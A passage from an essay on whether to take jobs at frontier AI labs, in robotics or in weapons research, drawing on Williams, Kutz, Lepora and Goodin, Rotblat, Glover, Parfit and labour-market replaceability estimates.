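Driverless cars mostly benefit passengers and pedestrians, while much of the harm falls on drivers, and a good average can hide this. But delay also helps some people and harms others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, while young and comfortable people can more easily wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats waiting as neutral, but it works better for cars than for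 superintelligence, because a government can compensate drivers but not the victims of an extinction.

The public has also had no say. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a developer should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before taking such a risk. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. A defender could reply that nobody agreed to the current 170,000 deaths a day either. But Bostrom's own comparison with surgery favours Häggström, because surgeons ask for consent first and an operation endangers only the patient who agreed to it.

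The people who describe the good future are often paid to build it. *Life after work* ends by advertising jobs at Mechanize. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu "a traitor" when he announced that he was leaving Epoch AI, a non-profit he had co-founded, for the start-up. Haggstrom suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Amodei's later call for a slowdown is some evidence against that, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that a group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

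Still, a reader can see the weak points in these arguments without knowing who pays the authors. Amodei assumes that the risks have been dealt with, Mechanize's founders assume that governments will tax the machines, and Bostrom leaves out future generations.

### The offers, if success would be good

On this view, the engineer should accept offer A only if they think extra time would do very little to make AI safer, or if they trust the lab to slow down before the most dangerous step. Someone who mainly wants cures should first look for a job working on them directly.

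The safety researcher should accept offer B. Making a good future more likely matters more the better that future would be, so optimists have even more reason than pessimists to want this work done well.

Offer C is the easiest to accept because robots spread one machine at a time, regulators can recall them, and the people they help are easy to picture. The roboticist should favour employers who start with jobs that are dangerous or that nobody can fill, and should support compensating workers who lose out.

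For offer D, the roboticist can point to survivors pulled from collapsed buildings. But in war, a robot that protects one side also helps that side attack the other. The roboticist should accept only if they would still be glad the robot succeeded after other armies had copied it.

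## The case from conscience: complicity whatever difference you make

In the arguments so far, the relevant facts could settle what to do. If a worse candidate would otherwise take the job, refusing does no good, and someone who cares only about results should accept. People who refuse on grounds of conscience care about what they take part in as well as the results.

### George and the weapons laboratory

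The best-known example comes from *Against Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's half of a 1973 book. A man named George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

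Williams chose the details so that nearly all of them favour accepting. If George took the job, his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Utilitarians judge an act only by its consequences for everyone's welfare, so they would tell George to accept and think the answer obvious, but Williams doubts that answer could be right at all.

Williams is less sure about his second example. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams accepts that Jim may have to do it, but denies that this is obvious. So he thinks consequences sometimes matter, and a person who agrees with him about George could still do something terrible to save nineteen lives.

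Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separate two objections in Williams's argument, one of which is to negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If that were true, George would be responsible for the zeal of the chemist who replaced him. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions.

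The other objection concerns integrity, which for Williams means acting from the commitments that make your life your own. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of those commitments. A utilitarian would have him weigh it against everyone else's preferences and give it up if they outweighed it. The result depends on what other people plan to do, so a stranger's eagerness to develop these weapons could determine what work George does. Williams thinks a person who treated their deepest commitments this way would no longer really have them.

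Williams doesn't think a utilitarian can reach his answer by counting the misery George would feel in the job. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational from a utilitarian point of view, and utilitarians should discourage it rather than give it weight. Williams compares this guilt to the feelings of a prejudiced majority who would be happier if a harmless minority left the country. Utilitarians who refuse to count that prejudice because it is irrational can't consistently count George's guilt.

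They could also argue that George's refusal might inspire other chemists. Williams replies that George isn't well known enough for that. This reply is less convincing when applied to frontier labs, since newspapers now report on researchers who resign from them.

### Is refusing self-indulgent?

A critic might say that George keeps his conscience clear while his children, and perhaps the victims of the weapons, suffer for it. Williams considers this charge as an accusation of squeamishness and replies that it adds no new fact about the case. Someone who makes it is only urging George to see his own feelings as a utilitarian would, and whether he should do that is the point in dispute.

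Williams gave a fuller answer in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. A self-indulgent person is thinking about themselves. They might give to charity because they enjoy being generous, and hardly notice the people who need the money. But George is thinking about chemical weapons and what they do to people. In Williams's view, integrity is not George's motive but a word other people can use to describe someone who acts on the motives that matter most to them.

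That is a good defence of George's character, but it doesn't reduce the harm that results from his decision. If his replacement finishes a new weapon a year early, George's pure motives don't help the people it kills. Integrity also doesn't depend on whether a person's commitments are good. An engineer whose whole life has been about building superintelligence would show integrity by accepting offer A. To explain why the engineer should refuse, we need to say what is wrong with taking part.

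### Three accounts of complicity

You can only be complicit in something wrong. In George's case, the wrong is developing weapons that poison people. The wrong at a frontier lab is harder to identify, since nobody there wants a catastrophe and none has happened. Critics can argue that the labs are already exposing everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent. If doing so is wrong, people who help are complicit today, even if no catastrophe ever happens. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or well worth taking, will deny there is anything to be complicit in. The accounts below matter only if the critics are right.

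In his book *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned much the same without any one of them. If responsibility depended on the difference each man made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the deaths. Kutz argues that people act together when each intends to do their part in what the group does. Each has then done what the group did, so each is accountable for the harm, however little difference they made. A navigator who hated the raid but guided his plane to the target still intended to do his part. He and the commander can deserve different blame because they had different roles.

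On this account, the engineer with offer A is complicit. Their part is to produce stronger models sooner, and it doesn't matter that the next candidate would have done nearly as well. The safety researcher with offer B may be complicit too, even if they hate the race. If a lab needs their methods before it can release a model, the researcher plays a part in the release. They have a better defence if their job is to look for reasons to hold the model back and they have the authority to hold it back.

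Kutz explains well why the engineer can't escape responsibility by pointing out that many others contributed. But his account covers many people, perhaps including the lab's cooks and accountants, so it doesn't help much in choosing between jobs.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how bad the main wrong is (*B*), how much the person contributes to it (*C*), how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*), and how responsible they are for their own act (*R*). Responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, whether they knew they were contributing, and whether they knew that the thing they contributed to was wrong. The blame is then roughly

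*R*(*BC* + *S*)

Someone who acted at gunpoint has an *R* near zero and deserves almost no blame. A person who shares the purpose deserves some blame even if they contributed very little. The contribution need not have been decisive, as long as it might have been.

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the engineer and the safety researcher both have *R* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.9. The engineer contributes a lot to the race, so *C* = 0.5, while the researcher's *C* is 0.1. If neither wants the lab to race, the engineer's score is 0.36 and the researcher's is 0.072, a fifth as much. If the engineer also enjoys the race and wants to win it, with *S* = 0.5, their score rises to 0.76. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, but they illustrate how two people at the same lab can be complicit to very different degrees.

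Catholic theologians use a much older distinction, which they usually trace to the eighteenth-century writer Alphonsus Liguori. Cooperation is formal if you share the wrongdoer's intention, and material if you help without sharing it. A shopkeeper who sells a burglar a ladder because he wants the burglary to succeed cooperates formally. If he only knows what the ladder is for, he cooperates materially. They hold that formal cooperation is always wrong, but that material cooperation can be acceptable for a serious enough reason. The reason has to be stronger if the help is closer to the wrongful act or harder to replace. So a theologian can give some weight to the keener candidate, whom Kutz would ignore.

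The safety researcher's cooperation is material, and protecting people from a dangerous model is a serious reason for it. The engineer's case depends on how you describe the wrong. If the wrong is a future catastrophe, the engineer doesn't intend it, and their cooperation is also material. But if the wrong is building these models so fast, the engineer can't do the job without intending it, because the job is to go faster.

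| Account | Offer A: training engineer | Offer B: safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Complicit, even if the next candidate is just as good | Complicit if the research helps get models released |
| Lepora and Goodin | Heavily complicit | Slightly complicit, and perhaps justified |
| Catholic tradition | Always wrong if the speed itself is the wrong | Acceptable for a serious enough reason |

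The Catholic account also includes a warning about scandal, which here means leading others into wrongdoing by your example. A respected safety researcher who joins a lab may convince younger engineers that working there is fine. This concern is similar to Ellen's complaint that safety teams help labs recruit, and it gives the researcher a reason to be open about their doubts.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

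Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He had already realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. That August he went back to Warsaw and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein found no mistake in his calculations and wouldn't tell him what to do, but said that he himself would refuse. Rotblat returned to England without his wife, Tola, who was too ill to travel and planned to follow. Germany invaded Poland days later, and he never saw her again.

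The fall of Poland convinced Rotblat to work on the atomic bomb. In a 1985 essay quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he explains that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never meant them to drop it, even on Germany.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. That March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, a longer excerpt from the same essay, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that this aim betrayed them. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared an arms race between East and West. When Rotblat saw how much money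 and labour the Americans needed, he began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb in the middle of a war.

Still, he stayed for more than half a year after Groves's remark, because the Germans might have found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on a bomb, and he asked to leave.

The security officers had a thick file on Rotblat. According to the file, he planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could prove that many of the dates were false, and the head of intelligence admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box holding his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York. For years afterwards the United States refused him a visa.

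Rotblat's career survived, and Chadwick was glad to have him back in Liverpool, where Rotblat became director of research in nuclear physics. His later move into medical physics hurt his career more. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, recounts that Chadwick told Rotblat he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took a post at a London medical college. Rotblat took the post in 1950, and the society did not elect him until he was 86.

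Rotblat's departure changed almost nothing at the time. Brian Cathcart's obituary, which appears in Philosophy of Science Portal's *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008), concludes that Rotblat had made no significant contribution to the bomb and had sometimes complained of having nothing to do. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than eight months after he sailed. He couldn't set an example either, because his colleagues didn't know why he had gone. His case is therefore a good test of whether refusing can matter when it makes no difference, and if you admire him for leaving, you already think it can.

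Unlike George, however, Rotblat had agreed to help build a terrible weapon because he expected this to prevent something worse, and he left when that reason disappeared. Max Born and Lise Meitner were stricter and refused any part in the project, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Rotblat's decision fits the Catholic account of material cooperation, in which you may help for a serious reason but must stop once that reason is gone.

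He thought most of his colleagues had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. The minority who did have scruples most often stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that having worked out his reasons for joining before he arrived also helped him, as did being something of an outsider there.

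### From the bomb to Pugwash

After Hiroshima, Rotblat decided to campaign against nuclear weapons. He organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. In the mid-1950s a Japanese scientist gave him an analysis of the dust that had fallen on a fishing boat after the Castle Bravo test. Rotblat used it to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which meant far more fallout than the public knew. He published this despite official opposition.

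In 1955 Joseph Rotblat signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that called on scientists to discuss nuclear disarmament. Two years later he helped organise the first meeting in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences became one of the few places where Soviet and Western scientists could talk about nuclear weapons. Martin Underwood, who wrote a book about Rotblat, credits them with helping bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

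It isn't clear that Rotblat did a lot of good by leaving Los Alamos. Leaving probably gave him more authority as a campaigner, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for becoming one, since at Pugwash he met old colleagues from the Manhattan Project who had stayed until the end. He also couldn't have foreseen any of this in 1944.

### Checking Rotblat's story

Rotblat published his account 40 years after the events, and parts of it are hard to confirm. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he remembered Groves calling the defeat of the Soviets one purpose of the bomb, which is a weaker claim than calling it the real purpose. There is no other witness's account of the dinner. But Groves testified at a 1954 security hearing that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the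 day he took charge and had run the project on that basis, so it is easy to believe he made some such remark.

It is also uncertain when Rotblat learned that there would be no German bomb. He told Sherwin that Chadwick gave him the news in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because the Allied team investigating German research found its main evidence later, in Strasbourg. Rotblat insisted on the date and thought there must have been earlier intelligence. A note in the New York Review of Books, based on emails with him, instead connects the news with the Strasbourg discovery. In both versions, he decided to leave after hearing the news.

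Rotblat's motives are the most doubtful part. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with his account. Brown, his biographer, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". Worry about his wife was the official excuse, though Rotblat admitted that it was partly true. He had also always planned to go home to Poland, so he may have left for several reasons. This makes him a less perfect hero, but it hardly affects the question of complicity, because he stopped taking part whatever his reasons were.

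### Wheeler's regret

John Wheeler also worked on the bomb, mainly on the reactors in Washington State that made its plutonium. He worked out why the first one shut down a few hours after it started. His younger brother Joe, a soldier in Italy, had guessed what John was doing. In 1944 Joe sent him a postcard with the words "Hurry up", and that October he died in battle.

Wheeler concluded that he should have started sooner. In his memoir, quoted in Nautilus's *Haunted by His Brother, He Revolutionized Physics*, he wrote that a bomb finished a year earlier would have saved 15 million lives, including his brother Joe's, and that he could probably have persuaded the decision makers if he had tried. In 1950 he went to Los Alamos to help build the hydrogen bomb. In *Regrets, thoughts on war* (Wheeler, 2008), recorded in 1996, he still called his slow start one of the greatest mistakes of his life.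 He explained that before the war he had thought only a single government could bring peace to Europe, and that only Germany was big enough to provide it.

His figure of 15 million assumes that a bomb in the summer of 1944 would have ended the war almost at once, and it leaves out the people the bomb would have killed. But even a tenth of that number would be an enormous loss of life. Wheeler accepted the negative responsibility that Williams rejects, blaming himself for deaths that other people caused, because he thought he could have prevented them.

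Rotblat had at least as much reason as Wheeler to want a quick end to the war. The Nazis had murdered his wife in the Belzec extermination camp, though he didn't learn this until after he left Los Alamos. They disagreed about what the bomb was for once it was clear that Germany didn't have one. Rotblat saw no remaining purpose he could accept, while Wheeler thought about the soldiers who were still dying.

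A person can learn from both of them. Wheeler's regret is a reminder that people who refuse may also be responsible for deaths, and nobody should use conscience as an excuse to ignore those deaths. But his regret supports building a weapon faster only when it would end a war that is already killing millions. An engineer at a frontier lab can make a similar argument about disease, which is why the harm from delay matters so much. The engineer would need to show that the lab's speed will save those lives without risking many more.

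### Ignorance, good intentions and a small role

Someone who helps to cause harm without knowing it usually deserves less blame, unless they should have known. Lab employees can hardly claim ignorance, because more than 1,100 of them have signed a public warning about the risk and their own chief executives talk about it. An engineer who has avoided the subject because thinking about it would be uncomfortable has chosen to remain ignorant.

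An engineer who has read the arguments carefully and decided that the danger is small may be wrong, but they haven't been negligent, as someone who never looked into the arguments might be. Even so, they would owe something if the harm came about. Williams gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Similarly, engineers who made an honest mistake about AI would have more reason than other people to help repair the damage.

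Good intentions affect how we judge someone's character, but they don't make a harmful project harmless. In Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a scientist writes of the people who began the atomic bomb project that "our intentions were good", but still thinks scientists have a great deal to answer for. Good intentions count for more when they change what someone does. If a safety researcher and an engineer both mean well, the researcher who reports a dangerous fault has a better excuse than the engineer who trains the next model on schedule.

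Lepora and Goodin hold that a small role reduces blame, though not to zero. Kutz thinks the size of your role doesn't affect whether you are accountable. Rotblat made little difference at Los Alamos, yet he told Sherwin that he felt a special responsibility because he had started work on the bomb in England on his own initiative. That seems right, since the person who begins a line of research often bears more responsibility than someone who joins a team of thousands, even if the team does most of the work.

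### When complicity might be worth it

Complicity may not always be a reason to refuse. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right thing to do. They discuss the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide in 1994, where people who had organised the killing controlled much of the food. Some aid workers left because their supplies were strengthening the killers, while others stayed because the refugees would have starved. Those who stayed were complicit, but they may still have made the better choice.

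The political philosopher Michael Walzer made a similar argument about politicians in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). He imagines a leader who opposes torture but orders it because a captured rebel may know where bombs are hidden in blocks of flats. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but is still guilty of a wrong, and that a good politician would feel that guilt and not explain it away. He would also like some penalty or penance, so that people don't come to do such things lightly.

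Critics find this contradictory, because they think an act can't be both right and wrong. But if you break a promise to a friend so that you can drive a stranger to hospital, you may have done the right thing and still owe your friend an apology.

This might apply to Carlsmith, for example, since he joined Anthropic while believing that a wiser world would stop it. But voters choose Walzer's politician and can remove him, whereas the public has no such power over a lab's staff. A lab employee may also become rich instead of suffering a penalty. Someone who takes a lab job on these grounds should therefore be willing to give something up, for example by donating most of their shares or speaking publicly about the risk even if it harms their career.

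They should also keep checking that the greater good is real. Rotblat's reason for joining the Manhattan Project, to deter Hitler from using a German bomb, looked excellent in 1939. But Germany turned out not to be seriously building one, and Rotblat later decided that the threat of retaliation wouldn't have stopped Hitler anyway, as Underwood (2009) describes in *Joseph Rotblat*. Lab staff who say they have to build dangerous AI before a worse company does make the same kind of argument, and they should decide in advance what evidence would show that it no longer holds. Even Rotblat wrote, "I am not sure even about myself," when asked to look back after 40 years.

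### What conscience says about the four offers

An engineer who thinks the labs are wrong to race should refuse offer A. The job is to make the race faster, so they can't claim that the harm is a side effect of other work. This holds even if a keener candidate would take the job instead, although that possibility matters a great deal to people who judge by results. An engineer who sincerely thinks the risk is worth taking doesn't have this reason to refuse, but they should be able to explain why they disagree with so many of their future colleagues.

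The safety researcher may accept offer B if the work protects people and isn't mainly a way of getting models released. They shouldn't let the lab use their name to reassure the public about things they doubt. Opposing the race is as central to some people's lives as opposing chemical weapons is to George's. These people can refuse without proving that their refusal helps anyone, but they should be honest about how refusing may harm others.

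Offer C is easier, because building a robot that does housework isn't wrong. The roboticist would become complicit if the start-up knowingly sold robots to people who would abuse them, so they should ask who the customers are and leave if the customers become unacceptable. If workers lost their jobs, that would be a serious harm, but it is hard to call it a wrong if the company and the government compensate them.

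For offer D, it matters who pays. With a civilian funder, the roboticist would no longer be taking part in a military programme, even though armies could still use the published method. A pacifist should refuse the grant, as the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers has refused military money. Someone who, like Rotblat, thinks force is sometimes justified could accept the grant for a purpose they can defend, such as helping a country resist an invasion, but should stop work if the purpose changes.

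## Does one person's refusal change anything?

A pacifist can turn down offer D without asking who will take the money instead. But someone who refuses because of the consequences needs their refusal to change what happens. Friends will often tell them it won't, because somebody else will take the job.

### Glover's chemist and MacAskill's engineer

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would do it otherwise. Glover noticed that if this excuses the scientist, it also seems to excuse hired killers and police torturers, because somebody else is always willing to do those jobs. Few people would accept that, but he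 thought anyone who judges acts by their results would find it hard to say what is wrong with the excuse.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But Glover's scientist can describe the act more precisely as taking a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the outcome would be the same.

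Glover looked instead at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who declines can look for useful research that the other candidate might never have done. Refusing on principle may lower colleagues' opinion of weapons work, and the scientist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer for years, and Glover doubted that people can keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their lives. But he admitted that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work might do better to accept. The engineer with offer A is unlikely to be in that position, since people who can speed up model training usually have other options.

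In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses the same reasoning to defend taking some controversial jobs. He imagines a graduate who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. If her replacement would have caused the same emissions, her choice makes nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations. He also gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

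He doesn't extend this to contract killing or child trafficking. For other jobs, he requires that the worker do no more harm than the replacement would, or that the harm be an unintended side effect of a much greater good.

Offer A probably fails the first condition. The lab wants this engineer because it expects them to speed up training more than the next candidate would. The engineer could copy Schindler and work badly on purpose, but that is the long deception Glover warned about, and a lab that measures training speed would soon notice. Donations might still outweigh the extra harm, though the engineer would need to estimate both.

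80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later became more cautious about the argument. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity apologised for sometimes presenting it too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Even if half the harm would happen anyway, the other half can still be a lot. The employer may also find nobody else at the same salary, or the second-best candidate may be much worse. The charity suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The engineer could ask the lab this before answering offer A.

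### Harms that many people cause together

A lab's progress depends on thousands of people, so even an engineer whom nobody could replace might think their own contribution too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one of them to notice. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

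This works for harms that build up gradually, but not for an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. AI development has features of both. Each improvement in training brings stronger models slightly closer, but a lab either starts a project or doesn't.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a problem that the second sort of case raises for people who judge acts by their results. They can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, even when many such acts together lead to disaster. A common reply is to count each act's small chance of making a difference. Suppose a lab drops one project for every ten engineers it fails to hire. Most refusals change nothing, but each has a one in ten chance of ending a project, so on average each prevents a tenth of a project.

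The philosopher Derek Parfit once thought that considering small chances and small effects wasn't enough to judge an act. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that we sometimes have to judge an act by what a whole group does together. Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (1987) that this leaves individuals without guidance. She argued that it isn't easy to work out one person's responsibility from the total effect of many acts, or to trace the causes of harm. Her objection applies well to a frontier lab, where the harm might also depend on chip makers, investors and people who misuse the model.

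Parfit soon changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that it is enough after all to consider the effects of single acts. He imagines 1,000 wounded men lying thirsty in a desert and 1,000 helpers, each with a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply all the men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but the men together still get a whole pint. If the cart is already full, an extra pint spills over the side, so nobody has a reason to add it.

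An engineer who is certain that an equally good candidate will fill the post is like the helper at the full cart. In practice nobody can be certain, and Parfit thinks this matters because you should try for the better outcome if you lose nothing by trying and there is even a slight chance that enough other people will do the same. How much weight to give a refusal then depends on how easily the engineer could be replaced, which is partly a question for economists.

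### How many jobs disappear when one worker withdraws?

When an engineer leaves the AI industry for good, the labs have one fewer person to choose from. They can raise pay slightly to attract someone else or manage with fewer people. Usually they do some of each, and the balance depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows when wages rise by 1 per cent.

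Suppose the industry employs 10,000 engineers, with e_D = 1 and e_S = 2, and 300 of them leave. Wages rise as the labs compete for the rest. A rise of 1 per cent makes the labs cut 100 jobs and attracts 200 new people, which closes the gap of 300. Employment has fallen by 100, or a third of a job for each person who left. In general, each withdrawal reduces employment by about

e_D/(e_D + e_S)

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Jobs lost for each worker who withdraws |
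|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that if 1,000 extra workers would change the number of jobs, one worker has on average a thousandth of that effect. The same reasoning applied to the example of the dropped project, and it answers the objection that one engineer's departure hardly affects wages and won't lead any lab to change its budget. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of the charity, put the usual effect of one person at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

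The effect varies a lot between professions. When a government or professional body fixes the number of training places, as with British barristers, one more or one fewer applicant changes almost nothing. Bankers can easily move to and from other well-paid work, so their supply is elastic, and 80,000 Hours expects an effect below half a job. People who work for charities often want that work in particular, so the effect there is probably above half a job.

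Scarce specialists may not fit the model. Some employers hire everyone who meets their standard and still have unfilled positions. The charity evaluator GiveWell hired this way, so taking a job there added close to one full worker. If frontier labs hire their best researchers this way, a refusal removes nearly a full researcher, at least until someone else becomes good enough. But scarcity can also have the opposite effect. A lab that badly needs a particular skill may pay almost anything to hire someone away from a university or a smaller company. The lab's demand is then inelastic, and the loss falls mostly on the replacement's former employer.

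A third of a job is only an illustration, because there are no established supply and demand elasticities for AI researchers. Even for occupations that economists have studied closely, the estimates are far apart. One study put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, while a later one found 0.1. If e_D is 1, those figures imply anything from a fifth of a job to nine tenths. Supply also differs between occupations, as Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025) discuss in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, so a figure from nursing may not apply to AI research.

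Even so, the calculation corrects the common mistake of assuming that someone else will always fill the job. In the earlier example, the engineer with offer A would cut training time by 10 per cent and the next candidate by 8, so refusing seemed to prevent only 2 points of that cut. If each refusal removes a third of a job on average, the average effect is (⅓ × 10) + (⅔ × 2), or about 4.7 points, which is more than twice as much. The engineer should therefore use a larger value of *d*, their effect on the chance of success, than the simple replaceability argument implies.

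The engineer gets this result only by leaving the field. Someone who refuses offer A and joins a rival lab has moved the harm to that lab. It also matters where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who fills your post leaves another one open, which somebody else then fills, and so on. If the lab replaces the engineer with someone who would have worked on AI safety at a university, the refusal has led to the loss of some safety research.

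### If the careful people stay away

Replacements may differ from the people who refuse in how much they care about the risks, as well as in skill, because the people most likely to refuse are the ones who care most. Economists would call the result adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the customers keenest to buy a policy are often the ones most likely to claim on it.

A forum post called *Devil's Advocate* considers what happens when thoughtful people take advice to avoid a dangerous field. If few others have the right skills, the field slows down. If it has too few contributors to sustain itself, it may stop. But a field that already has a critical mass will carry on, with fewer thoughtful people in it. The author believes AI passed that point long ago, and so encourages careful people to join the strongest teams and be "a voice of reason in the room".

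The elasticities allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 engineers worry about catastrophe. All 30 leave, a third of their jobs disappear, and the lab fills the other 20 with people who don't worry. The lab now has 90 engineers and may be about 10 per cent slower, but nobody is left to object to a reckless plan. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 30 would have done with their influence.

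A reader replied to the post that careful employees would have done very little, because these companies pay people to build AI, and anyone who decides against building it can't act on that decision and keep the job. This is a good reply for offer A, since the engineer's careful attitude doesn't make the training method less powerful. It is weaker for offer B, because a careful safety researcher may report a fault that a careless one would ignore.

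Refusal can also have a different effect when many people refuse together. Parfit discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Donald Regan that fits the lab well. Suppose you and your careful colleagues could greatly slow the lab by all leaving, but if only some of you left, the rest would lose their influence and the work would go on.

| | Your colleagues stay | Your colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
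| You stay | Second best | Bad |
| You leave | Bad | Best |

If you expect the others to stay, staying is your best choice, and the same is true for each of them. Everyone can then make the best choice available to them and still miss the best outcome as a group. Parfit thinks people who know that they all want the same thing will aim for it. Lab staff don't know that about each other, and an engineer who quits in the mistaken belief that the others will too loses a career without achieving anything. They could reduce this risk with a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to leave only if, say, 500 others sign.

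When a careers charity publicly stops recommending jobs at AI labs, it may influence thousands of readers and tell the public that something is wrong. If many people refuse to work at the labs, the industry can also run out of replacements. For example, if 300 engineers left and only 100 qualified outsiders were available, 200 jobs would stay unfilled, or two thirds of a job for each engineer who left.

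Glover describes how such changes can reinforce themselves. When some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence and stop buying it too. A field could lose its prestige in the same way, with each public refusal making the next one easier. He admits that nobody can predict where such a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so an engineer can't count on setting one off.

Some people have suggested that lab employees organise. In the discussion under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post that urges lab employees to resign, one reader objected that most replacements would be nearly as good at the work and care much less about the danger. That reader wanted careful staff to stay until many of them could press for a pause together. The author replied that the time had come and suggested a strike, then a union. Another participant liked the union idea but worried that a union might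 put salaries first.

One person's choice also raises a question of fairness. Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car does wrong because the others have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) notes that a person who cares about fairness may object to both. In a strike at a lab, an engineer who kept working would resemble the person who stops pushing, because the strikers would have to give up more pay to have the same effect.

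### Google and Project Maven

The best-known test of collective refusal in AI was at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In April several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

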